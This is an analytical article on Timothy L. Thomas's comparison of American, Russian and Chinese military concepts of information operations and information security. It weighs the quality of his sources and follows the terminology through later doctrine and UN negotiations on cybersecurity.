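# Timothy L. Thomas's comparison of US, Russian and Chinese information operations concepts

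## What did Thomas compare, and what evidence did he have?

Information operations are military actions that affect an opponent's information, information systems or decisions while protecting one's own. Examples include jamming a radar, breaking into a computer network, dropping leaflets on enemy troops and feeding false signals to a sensor. Armies had practiced deception and propaganda for centuries, but in the 1990s military theorists began to group them with new computer techniques. In the United States the result became doctrine, meaning officially approved guidance on how armed forces operate. Russian and Chinese theorists took up the same subject, but the three countries differed on which activities it included.

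Timothy L. Thomas, an analyst at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, compared US, Russian and Chinese concepts of information operations in a series of texts between 2001 and 2005. He thought the differences could lead the governments to misunderstand one another, and that American theorists could learn from the other two countries. Both arguments depend on his sources for what Russian and Chinese officers believed.

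### The analyst and his texts

Thomas came to the subject as a specialist on the Soviet Union. According to *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas*, a biographical note on the US Congress website, he had been a foreign area officer, an Army officer who specializes in one part of the world, and had directed Soviet studies at the Army's Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany. The note also lists his membership in two Russian academies, one for international information and one for the natural sciences. He had retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel, according to *Timothy Thomas*, his author page at the Journal of Information Warfare.

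FMSO's analysts work from unclassified material: foreign and domestic publications, and conversations with military and civilian specialists. Thomas's work carried the usual notice that his views were not necessarily the Army's.

Thomas wrote when the vocabulary was still unsettled. In *Cyber Silhouettes*, published by the Foreign Military Studies Office in 2005, he traces American interest in information warfare, or conflict waged with or over information, to the Gulf War of 1991. He quotes the analyst Bruce Berkowitz, who identified 1993 and 1994 as the years when the US defense establishment took it up. The joint manual on information operations, Joint Publication 3-13, followed in October 1998. Thomas writes sympathetically that its drafters had nothing to work from except existing doctrine on psychological operations, deception and similar topics.

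The Gulf War also shocked the leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, because much of the weaponry the coalition destroyed was of Russian or Chinese origin. In *Chinese Information Warfare*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Yoshihara (2001) describes that reaction and another burst of Chinese interest after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. Russia was also worried because it had lost its ideology along with the Soviet Union, and in 2000 it issued both a new military doctrine and a doctrine on information security.

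Thomas's first comparison covered only Russia and the United States. In *Dialectical Versus Empirical Thinking* (2000), he found it easy to list what Russian and American specialists had in common, such as their close study of electronic warfare and of other countries' command systems. He then turned to what he considered unique in the Russian approach.

Thomas added China to the comparison in July 2001. *Information Security Thinking* (Thomas, 2001) compared what the United States, Russia and China meant by "information security". The paper appeared in the proceedings of an international seminar on nuclear war and "planetary emergencies", and Thomas hoped it would reduce misunderstanding when governments discussed the term at the United Nations.

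Two texts followed in 2004. Thomas posted one, a paper on information operations, on the website of the Command and Control Research and Technology Symposium. The other, a set of briefing slides titled *Russian and Chinese Information Warfare* (June 2004), surveyed the two countries' vocabulary, authors and reported weapons but did not cover the United States.

Thomas revised the symposium paper for chapter five of *Cyber Silhouettes* (pages 74 to 88). The chapter quotes a draft joint manual of December 2004 and an Air Force manual of January 2005, and it cites a Russian article that he obtained in translation in May 2005. Its American definitions therefore run up to early 2005, while most of its Russian and Chinese material dates from 2003 or earlier. *Three Faces of the Cyber Dragon* (Thomas, 2012) ends with another comparison of Chinese and Russian concepts.

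### A critic of American theory

Thomas criticized US thinking as well as describing the three countries' concepts. Jacob Kipp, FMSO's director, wrote in the foreword to *Cyber Silhouettes* that Thomas "clearly believes that IO [information operations] terminology is inadequate as it stands". Thomas was blunter in his own introduction. He complained that the US military would experiment with any new equipment but was unwilling to experiment with theory. In Iraq it had given some information tasks to artillery staff because they understood targeting, which he called "simply wrong".

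Thomas sets out the case in detail in chapter four, which he adapted from a 2003 opinion paper. American manuals defined information warfare without defining war, and they had no entry for "information weapon", although Russian theorists asked how anyone could fight an information war without one. The joint definition of information superiority described an advantage over the opponent in collecting, processing, disseminating and denying information, but left out analyzing it. Thomas thought the Kosovo campaign had shown the consequences of poor analysis. NATO had near-total control of the air and the airwaves, yet General Wesley Clark reported 110 destroyed Serb tanks when some later tallies found only 26, because pilots had been bombing decoys.

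Thomas's largest complaint was that American theorists focused on equipment and neglected the mind, while Russian theorists gave both equal weight. He was looking abroad for ideas to correct a fault he had already found at home, and wrote of the need to "data mine" foreign theory. That purpose gave him a reason to notice contrast more readily than overlap, though it does not make his reading of the Russians wrong.

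### Manuals on one side, authors on the other

The United States publishes much of its doctrine in unclassified manuals, so Thomas could quote the joint, Army and Air Force definitions word for word. He had no equivalent for Russia or China. In chapter five, he wrote that the analyst must work out "a plausible description" from academic and quasi-official military writers. On an early slide in his 2004 briefing, he asks whether to approach Russian and Chinese theory by author, by source or by cultural habit of thought, and adds that "there is no official 'doctrine'". He meant doctrine on information warfare specifically. Russia did have a general military doctrine, and he quotes its list of information threats on another slide.

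Language made the evidence even more uneven. Thomas translated Russian himself, with help from FMSO's translator. He did not speak Chinese, so he relied on translations from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), the US government's translation service for foreign media. He saw the Chinese debate only through the articles FBIS had selected and the English words its translators had chosen, which is a limitation in a study of terminology.

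The imbalance was smaller in the 2001 paper. Russia had an official document on the term being compared, while Thomas had to piece together the American side. He searched the bills of the 107th Congress and found four that used "information security" and none that used "information-psychological security". This count shows which words legislators prefer, and Thomas accepted that American law deals with influence on citizens' minds under other names. One of the two presidential directives he discussed was still unreleased, so he relied on the charter of the group it had created. For China, he knew of no official doctrine and used the military press, two political magazines and a government research website.

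Three men carry much of the weight in chapter five, and they did not have equal authority.

S. P. Rastorguyev supplied the fullest Russian definitions, in his 2003 book *An Introduction to the Formal Theory of Information War*. Thomas says he "appears to be a very influential IW theorist" because Russia's Security Council had earlier commissioned a book on information war from him. The commission shows that officials wanted his views, but Thomas offers no evidence on whether they adopted them.

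Captain First Rank R. Bikkenin, a naval officer in the reserve, had less standing. Thomas relies on one three-page article by him in the October 2003 issue of the Russian navy's journal. Thomas is careful at first, writing "if Bikkenin's views are widely held". But he then infers a lot from a single item in Bikkenin's list, taking the inclusion of religious propaganda as a sign of how the war in Chechnya had affected Russian society and its armed forces.

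Major General Dai Qingmin was much closer to policy. He headed the Fourth Department of the PLA's General Staff, and Thomas describes him as the General Staff's proponent for information warfare. Dai published in *China Military Science*, which Thomas calls authoritative. Chapter six of *Cyber Silhouettes* points out that parts of his 2002 article nonetheless contradicted the defense white paper Beijing issued that December. Dai stressed active offense, while the white paper kept to the traditional posture of active defense. But the white paper also confirmed that PLA studies and exercises in 2001 had explored integrated network-electronic warfare, Dai's concept of combining electronic warfare with computer network warfare.

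### How well does the method hold up?

Thomas compares unlike sources: US manuals state an institution's agreed position, while an article by Bikkenin gives only his own view. American officers and analysts also disagreed with their own manuals. Thomas, for example, proposed a definition of information operations that includes the general population and covers the period from peacetime to the aftermath of war. A Russian analyst who applied Thomas's method to the United States, reading service journals in translation, could easily have reported his definition as the American one.

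This objection weakens some of his findings more than others. The Russian division of the subject into an information-technical half (effects on equipment and networks) and an information-psychological half (effects on people's minds) does not depend on any individual. Thomas found it in the military doctrine of April 2000, a Defense Ministry brochure of October 2003 and two journals, as well as in Bikkenin. His evidence for the exact Russian meaning of "information weapon" is weaker, because Rastorguyev and Bikkenin define it differently and he had no official text to decide between them. His weakest evidence is for a remark that in China information warfare goes on all the time while information operations occur only in wartime. He cites a January 2001 conversation with an unnamed Chinese expert.

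Thomas also lists Dai's six forms of information warfare inconsistently. Page 83 includes "intelligence", but pages 74 and 90 and the briefing have psychological warfare instead. The second version is very probably right, so a reader who consulted only page 83 would miss the psychological element in Dai's scheme.

Thomas also passed on some claims that he should have questioned more. Chapter five repeats a March 2003 newspaper report that new Chinese units had already developed weapons able to paralyze all of an enemy's electronic systems, including the Internet. His briefing slides summarize a Chinese magazine, *Contemporary Navy*, that mentions telepathy and mind control and predicts that low-frequency sound will be among the "super killers" of future wars, possibly at intercontinental range. He may have qualified the magazine's claims aloud, but the slides carry no written warning, and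 the same presentation also covers articles by a serving general.

Thomas makes a different sort of error in the 2001 paper, where he writes that a cinema in the 1950s sold popcorn and drinks by inserting a subliminal "25th frame" into its films, and that this "was ruled unconstitutional". He names no court, case or year. The claim is implausible because the US Constitution chiefly restrains government, and a cinema advertising popcorn is a private business. Though a small point in the paper, this is the only specific case he gives to show that American law protects citizens from what he calls "mind attacks".

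Thomas was usually open about how thin his material was. He himself used the phrase "plausible description", marked several Chinese conclusions with "apparently" or "appear to", and called one Chinese article the most authoritative "available to this author". These warnings are fair, but they tend to come at the start of a text, and by the end he writes about what "the Chinese believe".

Yoshihara was more skeptical about the same kind of evidence. China had published no official guide to information warfare, he wrote, and many of its open sources were "of dubious quality or reliability". Information warfare enthusiasts were a tiny minority in the PLA, where the older doctrine of people's war still dominated, so they had reason to oversell their case. Yoshihara also said Beijing might be encouraging the literature to mislead foreigners, though he thought China's gradual opening was making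 this harder to organize.

Chinese copying from American sources matters most for a comparison of terms. Yoshihara reports that Chinese authors had borrowed heavily from American publications, sometimes to the point of plagiarism, and that the Chinese had translated American manuals in full. Tavenner (2000), in *Toward an Understanding of People's Liberation Army Information Warfare Doctrine*, a University of Washington thesis, likewise attributed the overlap in vocabulary to what he considered an incomplete Chinese adoption of American airpower doctrine. Dai's list supports both accounts, since his six forms (physical destruction, electronic warfare, attacks on computer networks, psychological warfare, deception and operational security) match one for one the six American "pillars" that Yoshihara takes from a 1999 Pentagon publication. When Thomas finds Chinese theory close to American theory,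 he may therefore be looking at a translation of it. Departures from American usage are better evidence of Chinese thinking, provided more than one author makes them.

Yoshihara is not an independent check on everything, however, because he too worked from FBIS translations and cited some of the same articles as Thomas, including Dai's August 2000 essay on information operations. He also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding from a lack of public evidence that China had no capabilities, since states, including the United States, keep their offensive methods secret.

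## How do the three militaries define information operations and information warfare?

American manuals define information operations by listing military capabilities. The Russian theorist Rastorguyev starts his definition with a weapon, while the Chinese General Dai starts his with the conditions and targets of a battle. Thomas presents these definitions together in chapter five of the Foreign Military Studies Office book, but they are hard to compare even though they share vocabulary.

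### The United States

In Joint Publication 3-13 (October 1998), the US Joint Staff defined information operations as any actions that affect an opponent's information or information systems or protect one's own. It defined information warfare as information operations conducted "during time of crisis or conflict" against a specific adversary. Dropping leaflets on an adversary would therefore always be an information operation, but it would count as information warfare only during a crisis or conflict.

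The Army's manual of November 2003, FM 3-13, left information warfare out. It named five core capabilities of information operations:

- electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radios and radars
- computer network operations
- psychological operations
- military deception
- operations security, or keeping one's plans and movements from the enemy

Commanders were to combine these with "supporting and related capabilities". An earlier Army manual, FM 3-0, listed ten elements, including physical destruction and counterintelligence. Thomas complained that such a long list made it hard to tell what did not count as information operations.

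The second draft of a new joint manual, dated 14 December 2004, kept the Army's five capabilities. The target in 1998 had been information and information systems, but the purpose was now to "influence, disrupt, corrupt or usurp adversarial human and automated decision making". The Air Force adopted nearly the same purpose in January 2005 but grouped the capabilities into three: influence operations, electronic warfare operations and network warfare operations. It printed its new definition directly after the 1998 one.

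The aim throughout was information superiority. According to FM 3-13, a force gains superiority at decisive points by attacking the enemy's command and control while protecting its own, and automated systems then let its commanders decide faster. Thomas accepted the aim but repeated his complaint about analysis, that commanders often did not learn what information to ask for or how to use it.

American terms have changed since then. The Pentagon's finished joint manual, issued in 2006, kept the five capabilities but withdrew "information warfare" from official doctrine (Aftergood, 2006, *DoD Issues New Doctrine on Information Operations*). "Information operations" lasted until 14 September 2022, when the Joint Staff published Joint Publication 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations*. The Pentagon did not release the document publicly, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD publishes revised doctrine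 on information*, but a US Air Force summary of the changes shows that it rescinded "information operations" as a joint term. The replacement is "operations in the information environment", also the title of the US Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication (SDP) 3-102, Operations in the Information Environment* (2025).

The US services still use different terms. The Air Force kept "information operations forces" and added "information warfare forces" as its own terms. The Army prefers "information advantage", which the US Army's *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information* explains as holding the initiative in understanding a situation, making decisions and affecting how others behave. The Army avoids "information warfare" for its own work but uses it for what adversaries do, according to DefenseScoop's *Army releases first doctrinal publication focused on information*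 (2023). The US government has no official definition of information warfare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon has restored "psychological operations", the name Thomas knew, through the US Department of War's memorandum *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations*, which has deadlines running to the end of fiscal year 2026.

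### Russia

Rastorguyev defines an information weapon as any technical, biological or social means of activating or blocking processes in an information system, and an information operation as a sequence of actions that uses such a weapon to carry out a task. He defines information war as a battle between states, fought exclusively with information weapons, "in the sphere of information models". The attacker learns how the victim's system works and uses that knowledge to distort the victim's model of the world.

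According to Rastorguyev, an attacker using an information weapon first studies how to trigger programs of self-destruction, self-control or self-limitation already present in the enemy's system, then develops a weapon to do so, and finally uses it against a chosen objective. The system can be a computer network or a society. His means of affecting societies included neuro-linguistic programming, a persuasion technique with little scientific support. Under this definition, almost anything can be an information weapon if someone uses it the right way.

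Bikkenin's definition of an information weapon covers narrower means than Rastorguyev's but wider effects. The weapon penetrates a security system, then eliminates, distorts or steals information, and it blocks legitimate users. It ultimately disorganizes "all means of society's life support", including military infrastructure. A false television report fits Rastorguyev's definition much better, because it doesn't penetrate a security system. The US State and Defense Departments declined to define "information weapon", which became important when Russia sought international limits on such weapons.

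Russian writers agreed more about the division into information-technical and information-psychological halves, but disagreed about what belonged in each. In 2000 the journal *Questions of Information Security* put electromagnetic pulse weapons and special software in the technical half. The psychological half included the mass media, nonlethal weapons, special drugs and "psychotronic" devices, which were supposed to act directly on the mind. Bikkenin's psychological half is more ordinary, consisting of the press and broadcasting, leaflets, religious propaganda and computer networks.

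Bikkenin places the Internet in both the technical and psychological halves of his scheme, since it is a technical target and also a channel for reaching people. Thomas noticed this but did not mention a similar problem with deception, which Bikkenin lists as technical although it is usually meant to mislead a human commander. The division is rough, since the same action can have both kinds of effect. Still, effects on the mind make up half the subject in the Russian scheme, while psychological operations are only one of five capabilities in the US manual FM 3-13. In chapter four, Thomas himself proposes treating computer chips and human brains alike as "data processors" open to attack, which is close to the Russian division.

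The Russian aim was disorganization, or breaking up the enemy's system of command and control. Thomas reports that Russian theorists gave it as much weight as superiority and expected superiority to follow from it. Superiority is relative, so a force can gain it by wrecking the other side's control without improving its own. A 2004 slide by Thomas, headed as a summary of newspaper coverage, includes the stronger claim that success in disorganizing the enemy's control decides even limited wars. But the US Army's FM 3-13 also derives superiority partly from attacks on enemy command and control, so the US and Russian concepts differ in emphasis, and by less than Thomas's wording suggests.

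Russia has had an official military definition of information warfare since 2011, when the Defense Ministry published its *Conceptual Views* on the armed forces' activity in the information space. Vuletić and Stanojević (2022), in *Concepts of Information Warfare (Operations) of the United States of America, China*, give essentially the same definition from a later source. It describes a conflict between states in the information space that aims to damage information systems and critical structures, undermine politics and the economy, and manipulate the population on a mass scale. This covers both the technical and the psychological sides that Thomas identifies. The military doctrine of 2014 and the information security doctrine of 2016 also treat the information space as a source of threats, and in 2017 Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that the armed forces had set up information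 operations forces.

The usual Russian umbrella term is *informatsionnoye protivoborstvo*. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *The cyber-enabled information struggle* translates it as "information struggle", because "warfare" suggests an open and identifiable conflict. NATO's strategic communications center (NATO StratCom COE, 2021) prefers "information confrontation" and treats Russian activity in cyberspace as part of it. Russian military theorists generally avoid the word "cyber", according to the American research organization CNA.

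### China

In August 2000, Dai defined information operations as a series of operations in which the information environment is the basic battlefield condition. In these operations, military information and information systems are the direct targets, and electronic warfare and computer network war are the principal forms. This definition is close to the American one of 1998, which also does not directly refer to the enemy's mind.

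Dai's 2002 article lists six forms of information warfare: operational security, military deception, psychological warfare, electronic warfare, computer network warfare and physical destruction. According to Thomas, the rest of the article is almost entirely about electronic and computer network warfare. It mentions psychological operations only once more and the other three forms never again.

Those two forms make up integrated network-electronic warfare (INEW). Electronic warfare disrupts how an enemy acquires and forwards information, for example by jamming a sensor or a radio link. Network warfare disrupts how the enemy processes and uses that information. Together they cover the whole route from sensor to commander. Dai thought people and weapons would be of little use once an attacker had broken up the system connecting them.

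Chinese generals differed in how much weight they gave psychology in information operations. Dai included it in 2003, when he wrote that forces contest information supremacy in the electromagnetic spectrum, in computer networks, and in the cognition and beliefs of decision-makers. Other officers had gone further. Major General Xu Hezhen wanted a national agency to coordinate psychological warfare and a specialized corps to conduct it. Thomas thought Chinese theorists considered psychological warfare more useful in peace than in war.

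Thomas describes the Chinese aim as information control. Dai expected belligerents to compete for superiority but held that they needed control to keep the initiative and win. Tavenner also considered control a fundamental Chinese principle, but he meant the Communist Party's habit of restricting information in general, which he expected to hurt the PLA in battle because it works against speed and flexibility. Dai meant command of the battlefield's networks, so the two accounts support each other less than their shared use of "control" suggests.

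Chinese writers have since widened the concept. *Finding the Right Model* (Friedman, 2023) explains that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, treats all modern war as information warfare. The PLA calls the present stage "informatized" war and expects it to be followed by an "intelligentized" stage built around artificial intelligence. Dai's list has also changed. A 2006 textbook on campaigns lists four offensive forms (electronic warfare, cyber warfare, psychological warfare and physical destruction) and moves operational security to the defensive side. INEW remains in use, and lectures at the PLA's National Defense University call it the "core" of information warfare.

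China has changed how it organizes its information forces more recently than it has changed its terminology. In 2015 it created the Strategic Support Force, which combined electronic and cyber warfare in one service. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. Broadly, the Information Support Force runs the PLA's own networks, and the Cyberspace Force conducts operations against others' networks.

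### An illustration from Chechnya

The start of Russia's second war in Chechnya, in 1999, illustrates what these definitions include. Thomas takes the facts from a Russian author, V. V. Panchenkov. Over the whole of 1999, Russian forces found more than 150 control points and radio-electronic facilities working for the Chechen fighters. By the end of September, they had destroyed 77 of these with weapons fire, including 22 of 38 radio broadcasting stations. They cut the power to another 18 facilities. Meanwhile, officials opened press centers in the neighboring republics of Dagestan and North Ossetia, gave journalists videos and briefing material, and escorted them to selected places in Chechnya. In the first war, from 1994 to 1996, Russian media had been outside state control and the Defense Ministry had told journalists little.

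Thomas's Russian sources class both destroying the stations and managing the press as information conflict, the first information-technical and the second information-psychological. The strikes fit the aim of disorganization very well, but they fit Rastorguyev's definition of information war less well because he allowed only information weapons. An artillery shell aimed at a transmitter does block data, but counting it as an information weapon would leave the category with almost no limits.

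FM 3-13 lists neither physical destruction nor public affairs among the five core capabilities of information operations. It classes destruction as a supporting capability and public affairs, which includes dealing with the press, as a related activity. An American staff would have coordinated both with information operations but assigned them to other specialists. It could not have called the briefings for Russian journalists psychological operations, because they were for a domestic audience and US doctrine reserves that term for foreign ones.

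Dai's six forms cover the strikes directly, as physical destruction. INEW does not, because it relies on electronic and network attack. The press centers could loosely count as psychological warfare, but Dai was writing about attacks on an enemy, and these centers served Russia's own journalists. All three schemes have a category for the attack on Chechen communications. They differ most over the press centers, whose audience was largely domestic.

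### Is INEW the Chinese network-centric warfare?

Thomas calls INEW China's "nearly equivalent" theory to US network-centric operations. His next chapter contains most of the evidence against this.

Network-centric warfare is a way to organize one's own forces. In a 1999 book, David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein defined it as generating combat power by "networking sensors, decision-makers, and shooters". If a drone finds a tank and sends its position straight to an aircraft, the force can strike sooner than if the report went up one chain of command and down another. Integrated network electronic warfare (INEW), a Chinese concept, is mainly a way to attack an enemy's network of this kind. An attacker using it would jam the drone's link or corrupt the computer that assigns the target.

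INEW corresponds more closely to the combination of electronic warfare and computer network operations in the American information operations manuals than to network-centric warfare. Thomas partly recognizes this when he calls Dai's definition "similar to the US definition of IO". He also observes that the "active offense" Dai stresses is "totally lacking" in American discussion of network-centric warfare, but that is because American officers wrote about attacking networks elsewhere. Comparing INEW only with network-centric warfare would wrongly suggest that China plans to attack networks and the United States only to use them.

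Thomas had some grounds for the pairing. In both concepts, a force's strength comes from the connections between its units, and he shows that neither accounts for what happens when information is wrong or part of the network fails. Friedman, however, cites the China specialists John Costello and Peter Mattis, who see INEW as a departure from US-influenced thought. They consider it distinctive because it merged cyber and electronic warfare so that each covered the other's weaknesses.

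### How national are the differences?

Thomas attributes much of the contrast to national habits of thought, but the three militaries' concepts have a partly shared history. *From ‘Battle’ to the ‘Battle of Ideas’* (Lowe, 2010), a monograph by a US Army major, traces American information operations to a Soviet doctrine called radio-electronic combat. By 1974 the Soviet military planned to combine jamming with the destruction of critical nodes to paralyze or mislead an enemy that depended on radio and computers. The Americans responded in 1979 with a doctrine of physical destruction, jamming, operations security and deception. They added psychological operations in 1993 and adopted the name "information operations" in 1996.

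If Lowe is right, disorganization does little to distinguish Russia from the United States, because American doctrine had the same purpose from the start. His account also explains why the American list is so heavy on electronics and secrecy, since its designers wanted to break an enemy's command system. The Army looked to information operations to win over civilians only later, in the Balkans, Afghanistan and Iraq. Lowe was arguing against that later use, so he had reason to stress continuity, but the Soviet and American lists plainly overlap.

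Tavenner's account of Chinese borrowing from American airpower doctrine raises the same doubt about China. He thinks Chinese authors adopted the definitions without their full meaning. American ideas about striking command systems came out of decades of long-range bombing, which had taught planners how to choose targets collectively. The PLA had no such experience, so its officers could use an American term correctly and still plan differently.

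This last point partly supports Thomas. Concepts with common origins can still differ, and the Russian emphasis on the mind and Dai's fusion of electronic and network warfare remain real differences despite the objection. But given the shared history, a foreign-sounding term cannot be presumed to reflect a foreign way of thinking. All three countries' concepts include attacking the enemy's command system while protecting one's own.

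### Later comparisons

Roland Heickerö of the Swedish Defence Research Agency compared the same three countries in a 2010 report, which TaoSecurity's *Why Russia and China Think We're Fighting Cyberwar Now* (2010) quotes at length. He largely agrees with Thomas. He writes that Russia and China take a broader view that covers peace and war, while the US definition is limited to crisis or conflict. He adds that in China information operations are a component of information warfare, the reverse of the American arrangement. But he describes the 1998 American definition, which the Pentagon had withdrawn four years before he wrote.

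Vuletić and Stanojević repeat these contrasts in 2022, but they cite Heickerö for them, so this is not independent confirmation. They also repeat his statement that Russia and China have no publicly known official documents on the subject, which was wrong for Russia by 2022. They conclude that the three countries' concepts have "more similarities than differences", which fits the shared history better than Thomas's emphasis on differences does.

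Hunter, Albert and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and information warfare in major power states*, examine how each country uses AI in practice. In a summary in SecurityInfoWatch, *The Implications of AI-augmented information warfare on global security* (2024), Hunter reports that Russia relies more on disinformation and deepfakes, China imitates grassroots opinion on social media, and the United States concentrates on detecting such campaigns. These findings are at least consistent with Thomas's view that Russia gives more weight to the mind. They are weaker evidence that the United States confines itself to defense, because open sources would be unlikely to reveal a covert American campaign. Hunter's summary, published four months after China dissolved the Strategic Support Force, also describes the force as still existing.

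## What does each country mean by information security?

The three militaries' concepts of information operations differed most over audiences at home, and the meaning of "information security" differs in the same way. Americans use the term to mean protecting data and the systems that hold them. Russians also use it to mean protecting citizens' minds, society and the state from harmful information. Thomas's 2001 paper is about this term.

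### The United States

Thomas took the American definition from Joint Publication 3-13, the 1998 manual on information operations. The manual defines information security as protecting information and information systems against unauthorized access or modification, and against denial of service to authorized users. It divides the subject into computer security and communications security. The definition covers a stolen password but not a false news report.

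Thomas used a military manual because civilian US officials hardly used the term "information security." He found it only twice in the White Paper on Presidential Decision Directive 63, the May 1998 directive on protecting critical US infrastructure from attacks through computers. Both uses concerned public outreach. None of the four bills he found in the 107th Congress dealt with psychological security.

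These counts are weak evidence because that Congress had been in session for only about six months and bills on computer security could use other words. Thomas also treated a March 2001 report titled "Information Security" as military usage, although it came from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. But that report also discussed only technical systems, which supports his main point that Americans who used the term meant computers.

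Not all Western democracies shared the American approach. Sweden had a psychological defense department, which aimed to secure every citizen's right to correct and complete information, especially in a crisis.

### Russia

Russia produced two official definitions in 2000. In the May definition, information security means protecting the basic interests of individuals, society and the state in the "information sphere", which includes both networks and information itself. Information had to keep its integrity, objectivity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity, availability and confidentiality are standard aims of computer security, but objectivity concerns a text's content and someone has to judge it.

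Thomas attributes the May definition to a UN resolution, but it probably comes from Russia's draft principles on international information security. According to a June 2001 UN document containing a Russian reply, that draft appeared in the UN Secretary-General's report *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*. If the definition does come from the draft, the UN had circulated it without adopting it.

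President Vladimir Putin approved the second definition on 9 September 2000, as part of the Information Security Doctrine of the Russian Federation. It describes information security as the protection of national interests in the information sphere, which are determined by the balanced interests of the individual, society and the state. The individual's interests include access to information and "spiritual" development, society's include public harmony, and the state's include sovereignty, political stability and the unconditional maintenance of law and order.

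An American specialist would have recognized much of the Russian doctrine's list of threats, such as malicious programs, attacks on passwords and hidden functions in imported equipment. The list also includes mass culture based on violence, values contrary to those of Russian society, and the loss of the domestic news market to foreign media. The doctrine calls for stronger state media to convey official policy at home and abroad.

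The doctrine prohibits censorship, and the threats it lists include laws that infringe citizens' rights and excessive restrictions on information that society needs. But Thomas noted that it also makes the state's security system responsible for determining the balance between free exchange and "necessary restrictions". The state would therefore set the limits even though its own conduct was partly in question.

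Thomas doubted that the government would use this power well. He thought its handling of the war in Chechnya and of the loss of the *Kursk*, a submarine that sank with its entire crew four weeks before Putin signed the doctrine, made the promise of reliable government information "questionable at best". Others objected at once. ARTICLE 19 (2000), a free-expression group, sent Putin a protest letter. Yasmann (2000), in *Russia's New Information Security Doctrine*, complained that the doctrine used ideological language instead of legal terms, and the Jamestown Foundation reported that a Russian press-freedom campaigner feared a return to Soviet-style propaganda.

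Thomas argued that Russia defined information security so broadly because it had lost its ideology in 1991 and was trying to keep its culture and identity from disappearing too. In *The Russian View of Information War* (2000), he had also written that Russians gained access to once-forbidden information while many were still looking for principles to live by. This explanation is plausible for Russia but cannot account for China, where the Communist Party kept both its ideology and its power and still worried about what citizens read. Both governments' wish to control political information explains more.

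### China

Thomas takes his Chinese definition from an April 2001 article in the PLA's daily newspaper by Shen Changxiang of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Shen defined information security as preventing leaks when people generate, transmit, use or store information. The aim is to preserve the information's usefulness, secrecy, integrity and authenticity, and to keep the system reliable and controllable. He worried about viruses, hackers, programs hidden in processors or operating systems, and electromagnetic signals leaking from equipment.

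Thomas concluded that the Chinese understanding of information security was closer to the Russian one than to the American. Shen's article does not support this. His definition is close to the American one, and neither the definition nor his list of threats deals with citizens' minds.

Other Chinese publications support this. *Qiushi*, a Communist Party magazine, wanted an information security system that would combat superstition, rumors, slander and pornography as well as hackers. *Liaowang*, a weekly of the official news agency, linked the Internet to the education, health and minds of citizens. A government technology plan aimed to control "illegal and deleterious information" on networks. Thomas also cites the theorist Shen Weiguang's remark that information warfare is "brain warfare", but information warfare is a different term from information security.

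Thomas's verdict therefore fits Chinese policy better than it fits the definition he quotes. Elsewhere he more accurately places China between the other two countries, more concerned with the mind than the United States but less so than Russia. Much of his material on China covers practical weaknesses such as poor-quality computers, missing laws and dependence on American software.

China later moved closer to Russia in its international commitments. In 2009 both joined a Shanghai Cooperation Organization agreement on information security. The threats it covers include information that "distorts the perception of the political system" and of a population's "spiritual, moral and cultural values". Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee, quotes these passages in Just Security (October 2025).

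### The proposal to ban information weapons

Thomas wrote that UN discussions of "information security" could prove "very difficult", but he believed that "just minor compromises" would lead to common ground. He did not say what those compromises would be.

Russia raised information security at the UN in September 1998, in a letter from Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov. It defined information war as one country damaging another's information resources and systems while protecting its own, in wording close to the American manual's. A 1999 UN draft resolution invited governments to submit definitions of basic notions. The General Assembly adopted another Russian text, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2000), as resolution 55/28.

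Russia also wanted a ban on developing, spreading and using information weapons, a goal it wrote into the 2000 doctrine. Thomas thought Russian officials feared falling behind in a field with few legal limits. He also noticed a contradiction, because the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service included developing information weapons in his own definition of information war.

A ban faced practical problems whatever Russia's motives were. French (2000) reviewed the small literature on arms control for information warfare in *Restricting Information Warfare* and found agreement that definitions had to come first. One of the writers reviewed, Anders Eriksson, thought it largely impossible to prohibit the tools, because information technology is everywhere and has both civilian and military uses. A program that finds weaknesses in a network can help its defender as much as an attacker. Inspectors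 would also have had no reliable way to verify compliance.

Andrew Rathmell proposed restricting conduct, particularly attacks on critical civilian infrastructure, instead of tools. States would then need to agree on which targets were off limits, but not on what counted as an information weapon. This was the more workable idea because some Russian theorists defined such weapons so broadly.

Russian experts kept asking for a convention. At a seminar that Thomas's office hosted in 2007, Vitaliy Tsygichko compared the effects of information weapons to those of weapons of mass destruction. In his introduction to the papers, published in the Joint Information Operations Warfare Command's *IO Sphere* (2008), Thomas noted that Russia wanted expanded definitions of the term and a larger UN role in controlling such weapons. Expanding the definition would have made a ban even harder to negotiate.

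### From expert groups to a permanent body

The UN talks moved toward voluntary rules instead of a treaty. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) write in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* that the first Group of Governmental Experts, which worked by consensus, deadlocked in 2005. In the second group, the United States tried to prevent a treaty by joining Russia in proposing nonbinding norms and confidence-building measures. Further groups in 2013 and 2015 expanded these norms and measures and agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace. Russia continued to call for binding rules.

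The talks then moved to working groups open to all member states. According to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, the second group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, agreeing to create a permanent body. Pavlova and Painter (2025), in *The UN’s Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle*, warned that governments may have reached consensus by ignoring their divisions. The new body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in July 2026. Its thematic groups are scheduled to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

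The UN Global Mechanism's full title refers to "ICTs" (information and communications technologies) and contains neither "information security" nor "cyber". Thomas had hoped for this kind of minor compromise, but each side still uses its own vocabulary. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAIIS, describes the July session as a discussion of "international information security" at which Russia pressed for binding agreements. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the same body a mechanism on behavior "in Cyberspace".

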